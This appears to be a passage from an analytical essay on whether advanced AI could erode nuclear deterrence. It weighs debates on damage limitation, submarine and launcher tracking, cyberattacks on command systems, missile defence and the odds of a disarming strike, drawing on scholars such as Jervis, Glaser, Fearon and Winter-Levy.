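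In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global risks, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, gave an example from Green's work with Austin Long. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Navy never tracked them well enough for a disarming first strike, but a Soviet planner could not have been sure of that.

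This history counts against Jervis's 1989 prediction that mutual vulnerability would make superpower politics much less competitive. It is less of a problem for his 1984 book. Jervis knew that American officials were competing for advantage and thought they were making a mistake, so evidence that they kept competing does not show that they were right. Green himself notes that the nuclear revolution began as a set of ideas for changing American policy and only later became a theory of how states behave.

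Green's evidence does weaken the 1984 book in another way. If some officials had good reason to think one side might escape mutual vulnerability, they were questioning Jervis's premise, and their policy was not illogical. This defence works for spending on quieter submarines or better tracking, but much less well for matching the Soviet Union warhead for warhead, which would have done little to change whether either side could retaliate.

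Alexandre Debs, whose work Preble and Ruiz cite, offers an explanation that is easier to reconcile with Jervis. There were too few crises for anyone to learn which nuclear policies worked, so leaders stuck to the accepted signs of competence, including seeking superiority. Seeking it could therefore make sense for a politician even if it did nothing for the country.

### Two cities or twenty

Damage limitation means using counterforce and defences to reduce, but not eliminate, the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons can do. Winter-Levy says it has long been American policy, though it has fewer supporters among academics. Its advocates see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Kroenig argues that officials have a duty to save people who would survive a smaller attack, and asks why they should stop caring once the damage passes some threshold.

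Glaser accepts part of this. One warhead is plainly different from ten, so he thinks the ability to destroy most of a small North Korean force would strengthen the United States in a crisis. But after tens of explosions on major cities and transport hubs, he expects more warheads to add little, because the power grid, communications and ports would already be gone and the economy might never recover. An enemy able to do that much harm might not feel at a disadvantage, even if it would suffer more itself.

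With the original stake of 10, cutting the damage from −90 to −40 would raise the risk threshold, (W − C) / (W − D), from 10 to 20 per cent. Kroenig is therefore right that large reductions in damage would matter, even to a state that still expected to be hit.

Glaser objects that damage is not proportional to the number of warheads. If a state halved the attack on its cities and its economy collapsed anyway, the damage might lessen only from −90 to −88, and the threshold would barely move, to 10.2 per cent. Critics of damage limitation are right that no leader would call the loss of two cities a victory, but a leader may still prefer it to losing twenty, and the formula depends on how bad the outcome is. It is harder to know how leaders would judge the damage. Kennedy's remark about the missiles in Cuba suggests that some would consider even a couple of dozen warheads close to the worst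 case.

Kroenig and Glaser also disagree about how much damage the United States would suffer today. Kroenig estimates that Russian retaliation would destroy 12 American cities, but Glaser thinks Kroenig's figures badly understate the harm. Glaser also notes that the loss of 12 cities would fall below the usual standard for assured destruction. Kroenig reads this as an admission that mutual vulnerability no longer describes any of America's nuclear relationships, but Glaser was only pointing out what follows from Kroenig's figures.

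Powell found that a less vulnerable United States might become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack, because it would press harder in crises. In the example, a state that ran the full 20 per cent risk of losing 40 would double the chance of nuclear war, and its expected loss would be 8, only slightly less than the 9 it faced with a 10 per cent risk of losing 90.

### An AI-aided strike on 90 per cent of an arsenal

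AI could give this old dispute practical importance if it helped one state find and destroy most of another's weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how close to perfect such a strike would need to be. Winter-Levy gave the example of an American attack that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons. Scholars who accept the classic theory of mutual assured destruction would say that the United States had gained very little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate it. They would also think it dangerous to build the ability to try. Supporters of damage limitation would see a meaningful gain, and would add that American threats might become more believable if the other side merely thought such a strike could work. Winter-Levy thinks that how much damage a country would find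 unacceptable is a political question that technology cannot settle.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found it compelling that an attack with five weapons is very different from one with 300. But to reduce 300 weapons to five, the attacker would have to destroy more than 98 per cent of them. Destroying 90 per cent would leave 30, which is in the range where Glaser thinks further differences stop mattering much. Larger arsenals make the task harder. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports that in 2022 the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Destroying 90 per cent of those would leave 150, and leaving only five would require destroying 99.7 per cent. Some surviving weapons might fail or never receive a launch order, but an attacker could not count on that.

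An average of 90 per cent could also hide a very uneven result. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and that if even one submarine escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve a meaningful victory.

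## Could AI take away a rival's ability to retaliate?

States have mostly protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them, for example on submarines and trucks. Well before the debate about AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that both methods were becoming less reliable. They wrote in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that new technology had dramatically improved states' ability to disarm an enemy. Lieber explains in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate weapons threaten hardened targets, while better remote sensing threatens hidden ones. He thinks this helps explain why states kept competing for military advantage after the nuclear revolution.

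In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were at risk. This gap is serious because accurate weapons don't help an attacker who doesn't know where the submarines are.

### The case that AI could finish the job

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what a state might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its rivals but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overturn the nuclear balance and do as it liked with them. They raise the possibility, without predicting it, that AI could reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or produce a missile defence that stopped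 any retaliation.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more detailed argument about cost in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He holds that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but unaffordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends more than the attacker on every exchange. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while a rival without similar AI would pay more for each new missile than the leader would pay to counter it.

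Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. In his example the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring it only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. He bases his hopes for cheaper production partly on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28–48 per cent of their spending, and administration and business development another 21–22 per cent. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make manufacturing much cheaper. Pimpale expects that it would, because design and testing account for much of a component's price, but his forecast holds only if nearly all of these savings are achieved.

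An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, puts more weight on how fast technology advances. It argues that intercontinental missiles improved slowly enough for each superpower to protect its forces as the other advanced. If the United States had had fully developed missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI that automated military research might produce a leap of that size or larger. Even so, the essay concludes that an American lead probably could not undo China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and American doubts about a first strike would give China time to protect its weapons.

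### Submarines and mobile launchers

In their November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani described three ways to remove a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the weapons, prevent the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is vast, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint readings from many kinds of sensor and pick out patterns that human analysts miss. But the defender could jam the sensors or use decoys, and the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment.

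In *Undersea nuclear forces*, the study that Winter-Levy cited, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Stefanick argues that new sensors and drones will help defenders before they help attackers, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near home. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in guarded waters close to their coasts, and the United States had only 50 submarines to hunt them with in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in.

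Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, agrees. Sanchez found that only one of the technologies people expect to expose submarines would improve detection, and only gradually. That technology is AI that analyses the sounds submarines make. Pimpale, by contrast, expects satellites to expose submarines at scale. Stefanick and Sanchez examined the problem much more closely, so their judgement deserves more weight for existing or foreseeable technologies. It is a weaker guide to methods nobody has thought of yet.

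Mobile launchers look more exposed. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at sorting such material. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink by orders of magnitude the area an attacker would have to search and bombard. But many countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. Lalwani, drawing on a paper by Thomas MacDonald, mentioned decoy vehicles and netting over roads. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites.

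Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached a similar conclusion about an earlier American plan for radar satellites. Fairly simple countermeasures could probably have defeated continuous tracking, but China still couldn't be sure its missiles would survive, because the American arsenal was so large.

### Command and control

An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. The American command network has more than 150 systems, from warning satellites to bunkers. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit, so better tracking would not help an attacker destroy them. Winter-Levy therefore thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. An intruder might disable early warning or delay orders long enough for the attacker to hunt down more weapons.

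Hacking a rival's nuclear command networks would be difficult. States protect these networks better than almost any others and build in backups that run on different software. The intruder would have to stay hidden for a long time and couldn't test the attack on the real network without risking a nuclear crisis. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a response if the country has been destroyed. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority downward if a nuclear strike disables the leadership's communications.

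Researchers disagree about whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments for each side, while *Deception and Detection* argues that defenders have more to gain from automation. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's model Mythos more recently showed that AI can discover flaws in software. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could completely hack the warning systems that let a state launch before enemy warheads land. But he expects an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay those systems, or make their operators trust them less.

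Finding flaws in ordinary software doesn't show that anyone can enter a nuclear command network, because a state can keep its launch systems off the internet and rely partly on printed code tables. Winter-Levy thinks these networks almost certainly contain vulnerabilities too, but he expects states to use AI to defend them.

### Missile defence

A long-range missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. AI could help a defender predict the missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. The task would still be enormous. Winter-Levy put the cost of one proposed American system, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's, at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

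*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy a single modern North Korean missile soon after launch, because it would have to spread them around the whole planet. Even at Pimpale's price of $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million to stop a missile that he prices at $1 million. The ratio would improve if the enemy fired from many places at once, since more of the interceptors would be within reach, but the enemy could choose to fire from only a few.

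Winter-Levy, who recommended Laura Grego's work on this contest, concluded that the side firing the missiles keeps large advantages. It can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, and it can disguise its missile tests so that the defender's AI learns from misleading data. It can also use weapons that avoid the shield altogether, such as Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing partly because of concern about American missile defence. The United States is now planning a shield called Golden Dome. According to *Missile Defense Reimagined*, it may offer limited protection against smaller states but could undermine mutual vulnerability with major rivals.

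However, a missile defence wouldn't have to stop a full attack if most of the enemy's missiles had already been destroyed on the ground.

### How reliable would the strike have to be?

Suppose a state has 300 launchers and an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is p³⁰⁰. If p is 99 per cent, that chance is only 5 per cent, and on average three launchers survive. If p is 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 74 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a p of about 99.98 per cent.

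Missile defence changes this a great deal. Suppose p is 99 per cent, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and the defence stops 90 per cent of them. The chance that a given launcher gets a missile through is 0.1 per cent, so the chance that none does is back to 74 per cent. This is why *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats a strike combined with missile defence as a more serious threat than either alone. But this calculation leaves out submarines, which carry many warheads each, and other ways to deliver a weapon.

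It also assumes that failures are independent, which they wouldn't be. The whole strike might rely on the same tracking software. Suppose that software has a 90 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 10 per cent chance of having a flaw that lets a tenth of the launchers escape. The attacker still destroys 99 per cent of the launchers on average, but the chance that none survives is now 90 per cent instead of 5 per cent. If the software has the flaw, about 30 launchers survive.

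Linked failures can therefore help the attacker, especially if the defender's weapons share a weakness such as a single communications link. They can also help the defender, because one good decoy might save dozens of launchers, and the attacker couldn't run a full test to see whether the decoy would work. A defender that keeps several kinds of weapon is less likely to lose them all, because no single breakthrough would expose every kind.

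### Fearon's defence of the nuclear revolution

The political scientist James Fearon makes the sceptical case most fully in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for everything from current systems to superintelligence. He argues that AGI would have to provide either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence to undo the nuclear revolution, and he thinks neither is likely.

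His main reason is that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and no one can rehearse it. He can't see how any AI, however good, could reliably estimate the chance of success. In the example above, the attacker would know neither p nor how the failures were linked.

Fearon also points out that there are some decisions no AI can predict, such as a general's choice of a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private. But this unpredictability protects only decisions that are still secret. An attacker with sensors good enough to follow a launcher wouldn't have to predict where it was going.

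Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose 2023 book Fearon draws on, makes the stronger claim that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. He adds that defenders can use decoys to make the problem harder. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, because an attacker might need only a good enough answer about one country's forces, not a general solution.

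Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that even if AGI made one country enormously rich, it still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Like Jervis, he thinks a serious dispute between two such states would become a competition in risk-taking.

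Fearon complains that useful policy discussion is impossible if people can credit AGI with any power they imagine. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but he considers mass mind control fanciful. He also accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against an arsenal that didn't change. He expects the threatened state to respond, so his conclusion depends on it doing so in time.

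### What could prove the sceptics wrong

Winter-Levy thinks the answer depends on whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, show how slow adaptation can be. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a rival could find weaknesses faster than the United States could fix them.

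But some responses are faster. A state can disperse its launchers or build decoys much faster than it can design a submarine, while the attacker needs years to build a large missile defence. Even after a sudden research breakthrough, armed forces would still have to make equipment and change their plans. Generous and colleagues themselves think that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though perhaps with an arms race as a result.

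A hidden breakthrough would be more dangerous. Rivals could see new interceptors and sensors going into place, but they might not notice that an enemy had become much better at analysing data it already collected. American tracking of Soviet submarines is a precedent, though it was never good enough for a disarming strike. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* reports that the advantage began to fade only in the mid-1970s, after a spy ring told Moscow that its submarines were too noisy. For more than a decade, Moscow had not fully understood why its submarines were vulnerable.

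But keeping such a capability secret limits how the leader can use it. To coerce a rival, the leader would have to reveal the capability or at least hint at it, and the rival could then start to adapt. A secret capability is most useful for a surprise attack, but that is also the riskiest way to test it.

A state might also gain power without disabling its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical state that makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, and uses its wealth and propaganda to weaken resistance. According to the essay, Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, could decline this way until it collapsed politically. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect an AI leader to win more proxy wars, because threats of nuclear retaliation over such conflicts are rarely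 believable. The loser of the AI race could still defend its own territory but would have much less influence elsewhere.

This would be a large shift in power, but it isn't the same as dominating a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give up what it cares about most. The leading state would also have to guess which demand would push its rival too far.

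A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that a country that ran on AI might fear retaliation less, because it could spread its computers around and restore them from backups. The author replied that states that care about their civilians would still be easy to threaten, but worried that automation might give leaders less reason to care. Such indifference would weaken Jervis's premise even if every enemy weapon survived, because retaliation deters only leaders who find the damage unacceptable.

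### Acting on a false belief

Lalwani asked what a president would do if an adviser said that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might well doubt it, and would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons on an untested claim to act on it. American leaders held back even when they had a nuclear monopoly after 1945. Fearon likewise thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

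A state that fears a disarming strike can cause a disaster even if the strike would never have worked. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrents to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning. Goldstein and Salib think some might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically if the leadership dies. North Korea said in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such measures make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of an accidental launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack in 1983, and that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly called it a malfunction. Horowitz argues that states will be less likely to use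 AI dangerously in their nuclear forces if they trust their ability to retaliate.

A government might also attack before its rival's AI was ready. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They think rivals could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. But a state that believed it was about to lose its deterrent might sabotage a project that would never have made a disarming strike possible, and so start a war between nuclear powers.
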